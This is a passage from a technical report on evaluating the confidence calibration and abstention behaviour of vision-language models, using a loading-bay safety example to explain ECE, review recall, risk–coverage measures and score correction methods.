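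The constant model has a perfect ECE, but like the earlier model that wrote 90% every time, it gives every case the same confidence, so its confidence can't help decide which cases to label REVIEW. Its resolution of zero shows this problem much more clearly than its Brier score, which is only 0.008 worse than the original model's.

A real model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several scores for 10,705 answers from a small text-only model, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, tied for the lowest of any method, but its resolution was 0.012 and its AUROC was 0.57. No threshold produced a set of accepted answers that was 90% right. A probe on the model's internal activations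 had an ECE of 0.22 but an AUROC of 0.88, and it could accept 62% of the answers with 95% of them right. A simple correction then reduced its ECE to 0.006. Before that correction, an operator choosing between the two by ECE would have picked the stated confidence, which was much less useful. A larger model might state more informative confidence, but ECE alone wouldn't show whether it did.

### Bins, chance and missing numbers

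ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Suppose 270 of the 300 labels stated at 0.80 had been right, instead of 225. The model would then be overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.80. With one bin for each stated value, ECE is 0.06. With two bins split at 0.5, all the labels fall into the upper bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 87%, so ECE is zero.

Chance alone also makes ECE positive, because even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy on a finite test rarely matches its confidence exactly, and ECE counts every gap as an error. If the model were perfectly calibrated and the test had only 100 answers in the same proportions (60, 30 and 10), the average ECE would be about 0.042, almost as high as the 0.045 in the example. With 1,000 answers, it would be about 0.014. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that this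 bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and can lead people to choose the wrong correction method.

An operator can use simulation to check whether chance alone could explain the measured expected calibration error (ECE). A program keeps the stated confidences, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, computes ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the measured ECE is within the usual range of the simulated ones, the test hasn't shown any miscalibration.

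The same caution applies to each point on the diagram. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, uses the Wilson interval for a single percentage. The last column of the opening table uses the same interval. The 60 right labels out of 100 match the stated 0.60 exactly, but they are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 69%, so the diagram can't show that the model is calibrated at 0.60.

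The bootstrap is the usual way to compute an interval for ECE and the other averages. A program draws 1,000 answers at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. After many draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, the interval for ECE runs from about 0.03 to 0.07. This is slightly too high, because resampling adds chance variation to what the data already contain. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that such an interval may not contain the original estimate. If several frames show the same event, the program should draw whole events, because near-copies make the test look larger than it is.

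*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* also found that bins with equal numbers of answers estimate the error better than bins of equal width. Equal-width bins can leave nearly all of an overconfident model's answers in one bin near 1.0 and only a few in each of the others. The paper proposes choosing the number of bins by adding more for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses that method for all its measurements.

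Equal-count bins work badly when a model outputs only a few round confidence values. Ten bins of 100 would split the 600 labels at 0.95 into six arbitrary groups, and random differences between the groups would inflate ECE. One bin for each confidence value is better. Round values also limit the choice of threshold. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 sends another 300 scenes to the supervisor. The model also never outputs the 98% confidence required for SAFE, so every SAFE label would go to review.

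Real models often use even less of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. How a model is asked for its confidence may contribute. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain scenarios when it had to give a number, but in 27% when it could abstain and 14% when it answered in words.

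Some replies contain no usable confidence number. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) asked VLMs for a number from 0 to 100 and dropped 4% to 11% of the replies from the confidence analysis, typically because the model had added words such as "somewhat confident". The loss was far larger in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, where rewording the prompt left one model with usable confidence on fewer than 5% of items in three of five datasets. An ECE computed from the remaining replies describes a selected group, so an operator should report the share of usable replies beside it.

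### Averages that hide opposite errors

In the opening table, the 600 labels stated at 0.95 are 90% right, a modest 5-point error. Suppose they divide like this:

| Scenes labelled at 0.95 | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Together | 600 | 540 | 90% |

The model is slightly underconfident on clear scenes and overconfident by 45 points on ambiguous ones, where it is right only about half the time. Replacing 0.95 with 0.90 would match the average accuracy but misstate the accuracy of each group. It would also leave the orange cloth with the same score as the empty bay. An operator therefore has to report ambiguous scenes separately to find out whether confidence can be used to assign a REVIEW label.

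The errors are probably concentrated in ambiguous cases. Tao and colleagues corrected the confidence of image and text classifiers using majority labels, then sorted the test items by how much the human annotators had disagreed. The gap between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who chose the same label grew steadily with disagreement. In their constructed example, the error that remained after correction was concentrated in the ambiguous cases for all three correction methods. For scenes that remain ambiguous however closely they are inspected, they calculate the Brier and log scores against the annotators' vote shares.

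SAFE and UNSAFE labels also need separate figures, because a wrong SAFE is ten times as bad as a wrong UNSAFE in the loading bay. It also helps to divide the results by day and night, camera, and kind of vehicle, but each division leaves fewer answers per group. The 50 right labels on 100 ambiguous scenes are compatible with a true rate from 40% to 60%, which is precise enough to reveal a problem this large. Checking the SAFE threshold is much harder, because an operator needs about 150 SAFE labels with no mistakes to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%.

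### Calibration of current VLMs

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) evaluated stated confidence in commercial and open VLMs and found persistent miscalibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for eight open models from three families, tested on 2,012 questions about medical images. Its main results measure confidence by agreement across 20 replies to each question. The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each family.

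| Model | Yes/no questions: accuracy | Confidence | AUROC | Open questions: accuracy | Confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 74% | 96% | 0.59 | 47% | 81% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78% | 99% | 0.52 | 59% | 94% | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-2B | 70% | 86% | 0.69 | 48% | 73% | 0.78 |
| InternVL3-38B | 78% | 84% | 0.66 | 44% | 73% | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62% | 73% | 0.60 | 34% | 60% | 0.71 |
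| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 62% | 80% | 0.62 | 35% | 71% | 0.65 |

All eight models were overconfident on both kinds of question. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. When Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next size up in its family, calibration improved in 8 of 15 comparisons and got worse in 7.

A language model graded the open answers, and a human expert's checks suggest that it rejected some acceptable ones. Those errors would make the models look more overconfident than they were, but probably by only a few points, too little to explain gaps of 22 to 40 points.

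Qwen3-VL-32B closely resembled the constant model on 355 yes/no questions from one of the datasets, with an average confidence of 1.000, an accuracy of 80.3% and an AUROC of 0.500. Its 20 replies to each question almost always agreed, even on the roughly 20% of questions it got wrong. The loading bay question also has two possible answers, so agreement between repeated samples may be an unreliable measure of confidence there too.

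Stated confidence was no better. Its average ECE across the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters was 0.243 on yes/no questions and 0.419 on open ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or threatening to punish confident mistakes didn't reliably help. A simple correction fitted on labelled questions reduced ECE to 0.038 and 0.042, respectively, but left AUROC unchanged, at only 0.52 to 0.60 on yes/no questions.

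The choice of bins also strongly affects the error measured for the corrected scores. On yes/no questions, the error was 0.038 with equal-width bins but 0.109 with equal-count bins. Byun and colleagues evaluated the correction by dividing the questions into five parts. With ten equal-count bins, each bin in one part would have about 13 yes/no questions. Chance alone would then produce an error of about 0.10, so much of the 0.109 may be noise.

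All these figures come from questions similar to those used for the correction. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the images change. They ran more than 1,638 experiments on eye photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, using CLIP-type models, which don't write out a confidence. They adapted each model to a few labelled images from one source, then tested it on images from that source and others.

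In the baseline results, ECE was higher on the new sources for all 12 combinations of model and image type, and the average rose from 6.7% to 19.5%. One model's ECE rose from 4.4% to 33.7% as its accuracy fell from 69% to 33%. Another model's accuracy rose from 66% to 79% on new X-rays, but its ECE still rose from 24% to 29%. Accuracy on a new site therefore does not reliably indicate calibration there.

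Sharifdeen and colleagues also ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on the original source and on each new one. They compared the rankings by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average over 30 comparisons was −0.06, so on average a method's rank at one hospital did not predict its rank at the next. ECE also varied between training runs that differed only in the random seed, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points across three runs of one model.

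Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) found better calibration in an earlier study, *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*. They tested 35 VLMs, mostly of the CLIP type, on everyday photographs. After a simple correction, the average ECE was about 0.05, and it stayed low on sketches and artistic renderings. The two studies binned answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A more likely reason is that Tu and colleagues used the models as released, while most of the MVC-Bench results come from models adapted to one source of images. Medical images also differ more from most of these models' training data. A loading bay that adapts a model to one camera is closer to the MVC-Bench case, so its operator should measure calibration again for every new camera.

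### Whether confidence depends on what the model saw

ECE compares confidence with accuracy but can't show what the confidence is based on. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using models that describe the image, reason in writing, give an answer, and then state a confidence from 0 to 10. They call the written steps a trajectory, and confidence that responds to those steps "trajectory-grounded". Their main comparison is between Qwen3-VL and VL-Calibration, a version of Qwen3-VL that other researchers had trained to state better-calibrated confidence.

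In one test, researchers replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and measured how much the distribution over confidence scores changed. With a new description, confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter base model and in 82% to 90% for the calibration-trained version. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because new descriptions and reasoning had to keep the same answer, and the descriptions also had to stay true to the image. If two accurate descriptions support the same answer, confidence should stay about the same.

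Another test compared the model's confidence just before and one sentence after each sign of doubt in its reasoning, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence did not fall systematically. But doubt doesn't always have to lower confidence, because a model that rechecks a sum may confirm it or fix a mistake. The calibration-trained model's confidence changed by more than 0.02 after about half of the signs, compared with about a fifth for the base model.

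The remaining tests produce two trajectory-grounding scores (TGS). For TGS-self, Yang and colleagues hide the written description and reasoning while the model produces its confidence, and measure

TGS-self = average confidence with the text visible − average confidence with it hidden.

TGS-pair compares the model's confidence in a good trajectory with its confidence in a copy that has one planted error, in the description, the reasoning or the answer. The score is the average drop in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, over about 18,300 pairs for each type of error.

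| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| After calibration training | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| After calibration training | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Calibration training cut ECE by about three quarters or more without raising either grounding score. Yang and colleagues conclude that low ECE and grounded confidence are different properties. This already follows in principle from the constant model, and their results suggest that training can lower ECE without making confidence better grounded.

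TGS-self averages signed changes in confidence, so a model that uses its reasoning can still score near zero. For example, a model would score zero if reading its own reasoning raised its confidence by 0.3 on sound answers and lowered it by 0.3 on an equal number of flawed ones, even though this is ideal behaviour. Checking whether AUROC falls when the reasoning is hidden would be more informative. The negative scores are also close to zero, and the 95% interval for the smaller model runs from −0.037 to 0.013.

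TGS-pair is better evidence because it compares good text with bad. A drop of 5 to 8 points in response to a planted error is small, but some of the errors were hard to spot. Another VLM picked out the flawed version in only 72% to 76% of pairs, where chance is 50%. When the error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still correct, so a model that checks the answer against the image could reasonably remain confident in it. Only the pairs with a wrong answer clearly call for lower confidence, and the larger models responded most to those.

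All of these tests leave the image unchanged, so the model can still use it when stating its confidence. They measure whether confidence depends on what the model wrote about the image, not whether it depends on the image itself. The rise in AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.77 shows that the trained models' confidence better separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but it may reflect how hard the question looks rather than what the image contains.

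The results on two sets of broader visual questions outside the main ten are more worrying for an operator. Calibration training slightly raised the smaller model's ECE on both sets, from 0.317 to 0.352 and from 0.200 to 0.223, and AUROC hardly changed. The larger model's ECE fell, but its TGS-pair dropped from 0.145 to 0.011 on one set. As in MVC-Bench, better calibration on familiar material did not guarantee better calibration elsewhere. These models are small, but an operator can easily test a larger one for the same problem.

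The staged pairs of photographs in the test set show more directly whether confidence depends on visual evidence. An operator can show the model the photograph with the volunteer in plain view, supply the label UNSAFE, and ask how confident it is that the label is right. The operator then repeats the question with the photograph in which pallets hide all but a strip of cloth. If confidence hardly falls in most pairs, it doesn't depend on the evidence that settles the decision, even if the ECE is low.

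## Measuring whether REVIEW fires on the right scenes

Accurate confidence doesn't guarantee that the supervisor gets the right calls, so the operator also has to test the label itself. Suppose the loading-bay system runs on a test set of 200 ambiguous and 800 clear scenes, with these results:

| Scenes | Sent to REVIEW | Decided by the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 150 | 50 | 200 |
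| Clear | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Together | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Review recall is 150/200, or 0.75, and the needless review rate is 40/800, or 0.05. Precision, the share of REVIEWs that fall on ambiguous scenes, is 150/190, or 0.79, so a manager might expect about four in five calls to the supervisor to concern an ambiguous scene.

In the bay itself the share would be much lower. If only 2% of scenes are ambiguous, 10,000 images contain 200 ambiguous scenes and 9,800 clear ones. The system sends 150 of the first and 490 of the second to REVIEW, so precision is 150/640, or 0.23. The system behaves exactly as it did in the test, but there are now far more clear scenes for it to send by mistake. If π is the share of ambiguous scenes, r is review recall and n is the needless review rate, then

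precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)n].

Recall and the needless review rate don't depend on π, because each is calculated from only one kind of scene. To keep a precision of 0.79 in the bay with the same recall, the system would have to cut its needless review rate from 5% to 0.4%. The precision estimate of 0.23 is also rough, because 40 needless reviews in 800 scenes are compatible with a true rate from 3.7% to 6.7%, which corresponds to a precision from 0.29 down to 0.19.

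The two rates can also differ between the test and the bay if the mix of scenes differs. A test set full of mannequins and empty vests will probably produce more needless reviews than an ordinary week of images, so the operator should measure that rate separately on the random sample from the camera's log. Recall also depends on the mix. Suppose the test set has 100 scenes where pallets hide something and 100 where a worker may be standing just outside the frame, and the system catches 90 of the first kind and 60 of the second. Its recall on the test set is 0.75, but in a bay where four-fifths of the ambiguous scenes are of the second kind, it would be 0.66.

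### Combining the rates in one score

Pramono and colleagues rank models on TRAPSBench by the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS), which combines both rates with accuracy:

PECS = accuracy on clear scenes × max(0, review recall − needless review rate).

If the loading-bay system labels 90% of clear scenes correctly, its PECS is 0.90 × (0.75 − 0.05), or 0.63. The difference in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic from a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests.

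A system that reviews every scene scores zero because its recall and needless review rate are both 1. A system that reviews none also scores zero because both rates are 0, even if it labels every clear scene correctly. A system that sends a random 30% of scenes to the supervisor also scores zero on average.

However, systems that make very different errors can have the same product. A system with a recall of 0.95 and a needless review rate of 0.25 has the same J as the example, 0.70. It misses far fewer ambiguous scenes, but in the bay it would send 26% of all images to the supervisor instead of 6.4%. PECS gives the same weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of needless reviews, although in 10,000 images from the bay the first is 2 scenes and the second is 98. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-5 Pro and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL both scored about 0.45 on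 TRAPSBench, but their needless abstention rates were 1.7% and 5.5%.

Needless reviews also count twice, since a clear scene sent to the supervisor does not count as a correct label. In the example, accuracy is 90% because the system labelled 720 clear scenes correctly, reviewed 40 and got 40 wrong. PECS also ignores how the system labelled the 50 ambiguous scenes it did not send for review. It would be 0.63 whether the system called them all UNSAFE or all SAFE, although calling them SAFE is much more dangerous. An operator who uses PECS to compare models should therefore report its three parts beside it.

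### Risk and coverage

All the measures so far need scenes that somebody has marked as ambiguous or clear, and they describe the system at one setting. If the system uses a score and a threshold, the operator can instead examine every setting at once, and only has to know which labels were right. The table of 1,000 answers used earlier to measure calibration, which comes from a different test, gives three possible settings:

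| Labels the system accepts | Coverage | Wrong labels | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 175 of 1,000 | 17.5% |
| Confidence of 0.80 or more | 90% | 135 of 900 | 15% |
| Confidence of 0.95 | 60% | 60 of 600 | 10% |

The area under the curve of risk plotted against coverage (the risk–coverage curve) is called AURC. Lower values are better, and this report used the measure earlier to compare image libraries. AURC is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on up to all of them. Many answers here have the same confidence, so their order is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles such ties by using the error rate expected if tied answers were ordered randomly. With this method, the AURC here is 0.115. A random ranking of all the answers would give 0.175, the overall error rate, and a perfect ranking, with every right label ahead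 of every wrong one, would give 0.016.

AURC and AUROC use the stated percentages only to rank the answers, so correcting the percentages without changing the ranking leaves both unchanged. AURC, unlike AUROC, also rises with the number of errors.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. A wrong answer in first place raises the error rate at every level of coverage, and at low coverage it raises it enormously. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes AURC as a weighted sum of errors, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Among N answers, an error in position k adds

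(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N).

With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds 0.0075 and an error in position 500 adds 0.0007, about an eleventh as much.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues compared two methods and found that AURC gave a worse score to the one that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. A handful of confident errors, out of 446 errors in all, accounted for much of that method's worse score. The photographs involved were highly ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure labeling mistakes.

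Their alternative, AUGRC, changes the quantity on the vertical axis. It counts the wrong labels that the system accepts as a share of all scenes, including those it sends to review. For the three settings above, this "generalized risk" is 17.5%, 13.5% and 6%. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC also has a simple formula in terms of AUROC and accuracy, a:

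AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

With the example's accuracy of 0.825 and AUROC of 0.67, the AUGRC is 0.063, which means that 6.3% of scenes get a wrong label that nobody reviews, averaged over all levels of coverage. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

AUGRC seems the safer choice for ambiguous scenes, where the answer key may contain mistakes. But if a site can accept only very few errors, its results will depend on the model's confident mistakes, so giving them extra weight may be reasonable. Both areas also average over settings that no operator would choose, such as 5% coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest leaving out any part of the curve known to be irrelevant.

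Coverage at a fixed risk avoids the average by measuring the largest share of scenes the system can decide while keeping its error rate on those scenes at or below a limit. In the example, it is 90% for a 15% limit and 60% for a 10% limit. For a 5% limit it is zero, because even the most confident group is wrong 10% of the time.

The coverage figure is a best case. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* that researchers find the threshold on the same test data they use to report coverage, which an operator can't do with future scenes. The figure is also noisy when the error limit is strict. For example, if the most confident answer is wrong, the system needs 99 right answers after it to bring the error rate down to 1%.

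### Putting a price on wrong answers

Some managers may find it easier to say how bad a mistake is than to name an acceptable error rate. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, propose a score for this case called effective reliability. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, and the score is the average over all questions. (Partly right answers earn part of a point.)

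If an answer has a probability q of being right, giving it earns q − c(1 − q) on average. This is above zero only when

q > c/(1 + c).

With c = 5, the system should answer only if it is more than 83.3% likely to be right. The table applies three penalties to the three settings, with a fourth row for a system that reviews everything.

| Coverage | Risk | c = 1 | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
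| 100% | 17.5% | 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.93 |
| 90% | 15% | 0.63 | 0.09 | −0.59 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.48 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With c = 5, the best setting is 60% coverage, because the 300 labels with a confidence of 0.80 are right only 75% of the time and accepting them would lower the score by 0.15. With c = 1, the best setting is to accept everything. With c = 10, it is to accept nothing, because the required accuracy of 90.9% is just above the most confident group's 90%. The highest possible score is the model's accuracy, 0.825 here, which a system would reach by abstaining on every error and nothing else.

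This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + c, so the penalty for an abstention is 1/(1 + c) of the penalty for an error. The penalties used earlier for the loading bay would need c = 49 for SAFE labels and c = 4 for UNSAFE ones, so a single value of c can't represent them.

Effective reliability also scores every abstention zero, whether the image shows the orange cloth or an empty bay. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores the two differently. An abstention earns 1 point if the question can't be answered and loses C points if it can, and each question has its own penalty, L, for a wrong answer. For a question that can be answered, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With L = 5 and C = 2, that threshold is 50%, compared with 83.3% if abstaining scored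 zero.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models on 15,000 text questions and used language models to judge how serious each error would be. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered the most answerable questions, 75% compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini declined 92% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 62% for GPT, and got the highest overall score, 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with GPT's 0.730.

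Half of the questions in UtilityBench call for a refusal, which favours a cautious model. Judging by the published rates, Gemini also declined about 23% of the answerable questions, and GPT about 3%. With a penalty of 5 points for each error and 2 for each needless refusal, Gemini would have the higher average score if half the questions were unanswerable, but GPT would if only 2% were. An operator therefore has to recalculate any such score for the site's own mix of scenes, as with precision.

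### Coverage on visual questions since 2022

Whitehead and colleagues were the first to evaluate abstention this way for models that answer questions about images. They used VQA v2, a large collection of questions about everyday photographs, with ten human answers per question. A model's answer gets full credit if it matches at least four of these and partial credit if it matches one to three. Of 214,000 questions, they used 86,000 to train methods for abstaining, 22,000 to adjust them and 106,000 for the final test.

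The study compared three scores for each of four models. The simplest was the maximum probability, also called the raw softmax score. The second was the same probability after a calibration step that can change the ranking of the answers. The third came from a trained selector, a small network that predicts the answer's accuracy from the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer.

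The most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, was right about 70% of the time, but with a limit of 1% risk, its raw scores allowed it to answer only 6.8% of the questions. Calibration raised this to 12.4% and the selector to 15.6%. A perfect ranking would have allowed 65.7%. At a limit of 20% risk, the raw scores gave 82.3% coverage and the selector 82.7%, so the choice of signal matters most to an operator who can accept few errors. A more accurate model also wasn't always better at a strict limit, since ViLBERT was 2.5 points less accurate than CLIP-ViL but its raw scores gave slightly higher coverage at 1% risk.

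The selector needed both the image and the text. In a separate comparison, a selector that used only the question reached 0.02% coverage at 1% risk, and one that used only the image reached 0%.

Later studies used the same test questions and raised coverage considerably:

| Study | Model | Accuracy | Coverage at 1% risk, raw scores | Coverage at 1% risk, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehead and colleagues, 2022 | CLIP-ViL | 70% | 6.8% | 15.6% |
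| Dancette and colleagues, 2023 | OFA-Large | 78% | 16.3% | 32.9% |
| Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025 | BEiT-3 large | 79% | 32.2% | 37.1% |

A model may have memorised the answers to its training questions, so its record on them makes it look too reliable. To avoid training a selector on such records, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, split the training data into ten parts and trained ten models, each without one part. They recorded how each model did on the part it hadn't seen, then used these records to train the selector for the final model.

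"Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers" reports 32.9% coverage at 1% risk, meaning the model could answer 32.9% of the questions while getting 1% of those answers wrong. The paper describes this as double the previous best, but most of the gain came from using a better model. OFA-Large already reached 30.9% with a selector trained by the 2022 method, so the new training method added about 2 points. Coverage at 1% risk fell to 25.4% when 10% of the test questions came from AdVQA, a set that people wrote to defeat such models. On the same mix, the model's raw confidence scores allowed only 1.3%.

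Wieczorek and colleagues changed how the model itself is trained. Their method learns a range of plausible values for each weight, then answers each question with 64 sampled versions of the model. The score is the average confidence minus its standard deviation, so answers rank lower when the versions disagree. Coverage rose by about 5 points with almost no change in accuracy.

The models in all three studies are small by current standards. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) uses stronger models, including o3 and Gemini-3-Pro, and harder images. The model must return image crops as evidence for its answer. A smaller model then scores whether the answer seems right, whether the crops show the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer fits the crops.

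On a test of fine detail in high-resolution photographs, where Gemini-3-Pro's overall accuracy was 94%, this let the model answer 95% of the questions at 5% risk. On VizWiz, which contains questions blind people asked about their own photographs, its overall accuracy was 44%, and it could answer only 8% of the questions even at 20% risk. A stronger model doesn't remove the problem if the site's images are hard.

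Results on HR-Bench-8k, another high-resolution test, also show why an operator shouldn't rely on one measure. A selector that predicted only whether Gemini's answer was right had a better (lower) AURC than SIEVES, 0.035 against 0.044. But at 1% risk, it covered 4.5% of the questions, while SIEVES covered 14.4%.

Coverage at a fixed risk assumes the best threshold, so it doesn't measure how well a threshold chosen in advance works. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also set a threshold on separate questions, applied it unchanged to o3's answers and measured effective reliability with c = 2. SIEVES scored 0.18 on HR-Bench-8k, but answering every question would have scored about 0.46, because o3 was right on 82% of them. The threshold was evidently much too cautious there. It helped on VizWiz, where SIEVES scored 0.06 and answering everything would have scored about −0.59.

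Whitehead and colleagues noticed that some of the questions their system declined were ambiguous or unanswerable, but risk and coverage don't separate these from questions that are merely hard. A site could therefore match the best figures in the table and still have poor review recall.

### Choosing a measure

| What the operator wants to know | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many ambiguous scenes reach the supervisor? | Review recall, for each kind of ambiguity |
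| How many clear scenes does the supervisor see for nothing? | Needless review rate, on a random sample from the log |
| What share of calls will concern an ambiguous scene? | Precision, recalculated for the site's own mix |
| Which model or prompt best separates ambiguous scenes from clear ones? | PECS, with its three parts |
| Which score best ranks likely errors, before anyone sets a threshold? | AUGRC or AURC |
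| How much can the system decide within an error limit? | Coverage at that risk |
| Is this threshold worth using, given the cost of a mistake? | Effective reliability on new scenes |

The first four need a test set that separates ambiguous scenes from clear ones. The other three need only the right answers, so an operator can compute them from inspection records.

### Refusals for other reasons

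A model may decline to label a scene for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. Suppose a worker lies injured beside a forklift and the model replies that it can't discuss images of injuries. The scene is clearly UNSAFE. Code that treats every reply it can't parse as an abstention will rightly call the supervisor, but the reply doesn't show that the model can recognise ambiguity.

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) sort replies to unanswerable questions about images into attempted answers, refusals that cite missing evidence, refusals that cite safety, and refusals with no clear reason. They tested three small open models with different instructions. One instruction was to refuse harmful requests and answer all others normally. When it came before the question, one model's refusal rate rose by 13 points, even though none of the questions was harmful.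 An operator who looked only at the total refusal rate would have thought the model had become better at noticing missing evidence.

A model's refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while the questions it refuses change. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, moving the safety instruction from before the question to after it changed the refusal rate by less than 1 percentage point, but about 15% of the questions switched between an answer and a refusal.

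Counting safety refusals as REVIEW labels affects review recall most. If 30 of the 150 ambiguous scenes sent to REVIEW in the opening table were safety refusals, the model detected missing evidence in only 120 of 200, and recall drops from 0.75 to 0.60. Those 30 refusals could become SAFE or UNSAFE labels when the provider changes its safety training. They should still count towards the supervisor's workload, and a safety refusal on a clear scene is still a needless review.

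Suresh and colleagues also found that further training to encourage refusals can produce replies that both refuse and answer, such as "I can't be certain, but the bay looks safe." A program searching for "safe" would let work continue, while one searching for "can't" would call the supervisor. Requiring exactly one label and a separate reason avoids that confusion and lets the operator count only the REVIEWs that name something missing from the image. The stated reason may not be the real one, so the operator should also check it against the matched pairs in the test set.

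## Setting the threshold and bounding the error rate

A risk–coverage curve shows how every threshold would have worked on past scenes, but the operator has to run the system on one of them. Choosing it takes four steps:

1. Split the calibration set at random into two halves, keeping all frames of one event together.
2. If the threshold comes from costs, use the first half to correct the scores.
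3. Choose the threshold on the first half.
4. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to the second half and count the errors among the scenes the system decides.

A cost-based rule such as "review any scene with more than a 2% chance of danger" works only if a score of 2% means a 2% chance. If the site has set an error limit instead, the operator can skip correcting the scores, because only their order matters. The second half should be a random sample from the camera's log, with no extra ambiguous scenes added, so that the error rate applies to the mix of scenes at the site.

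### Correcting the scores

A model computes a number called a logit for each label, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before that conversion. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) notes that this changes the probabilities but never the predicted label.

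With two labels, the correction raises the odds to the power 1/T. If the model gives SAFE a probability of 98%, the odds are 49 to 1. With T = 2, the corrected odds are the square root of that, 7 to 1, or a probability of 87.5%. A probability of 80% falls to 67%, and 50% stays at 50%. To find T, a program tries many values on the first half of the calibration set and keeps the one with the best average log score. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) mentions expected calibration error as another target, but that depends on the choice of bins. The same method works on stated confidence, but the operator must first cap answers of "100%" because infinite odds stay infinite at any temperature.

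Temperature scaling can't improve the ranking of scenes when there are two labels. Let d be the difference between the two logits. The confidence in the top label is

1 / (1 + e^(−|d|/T)).

With two labels, the top score after temperature scaling rises with |d|, the absolute difference between the two logits, so scenes keep their order at any positive temperature T. Each threshold on the old scores therefore has a matching threshold on the new ones that accepts the same scenes and makes the same errors, and the risk–coverage curve stays the same. With three labels, the order can change. A scene scored 55%, 22.5% and 22.5% ranks above one scored 52%, 47% and 1%, but at T = 2 their top scores become 44% and 48%, which reverses the ranking.

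A single temperature also can't correct a model that leans towards one label, because it leaves a predicted probability of 50% unchanged. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the scores, adds an offset that can correct this bias.

Isotonic regression makes a weaker assumption, that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right. Suppose eight calibration answers, in order of rising confidence, turn out to be wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right and right. The method works as follows:

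1. Write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, merge the two into a group and give both the group's average.
3. Repeat with whole groups until the values never fall: 0, ½, ½, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 1, 1.

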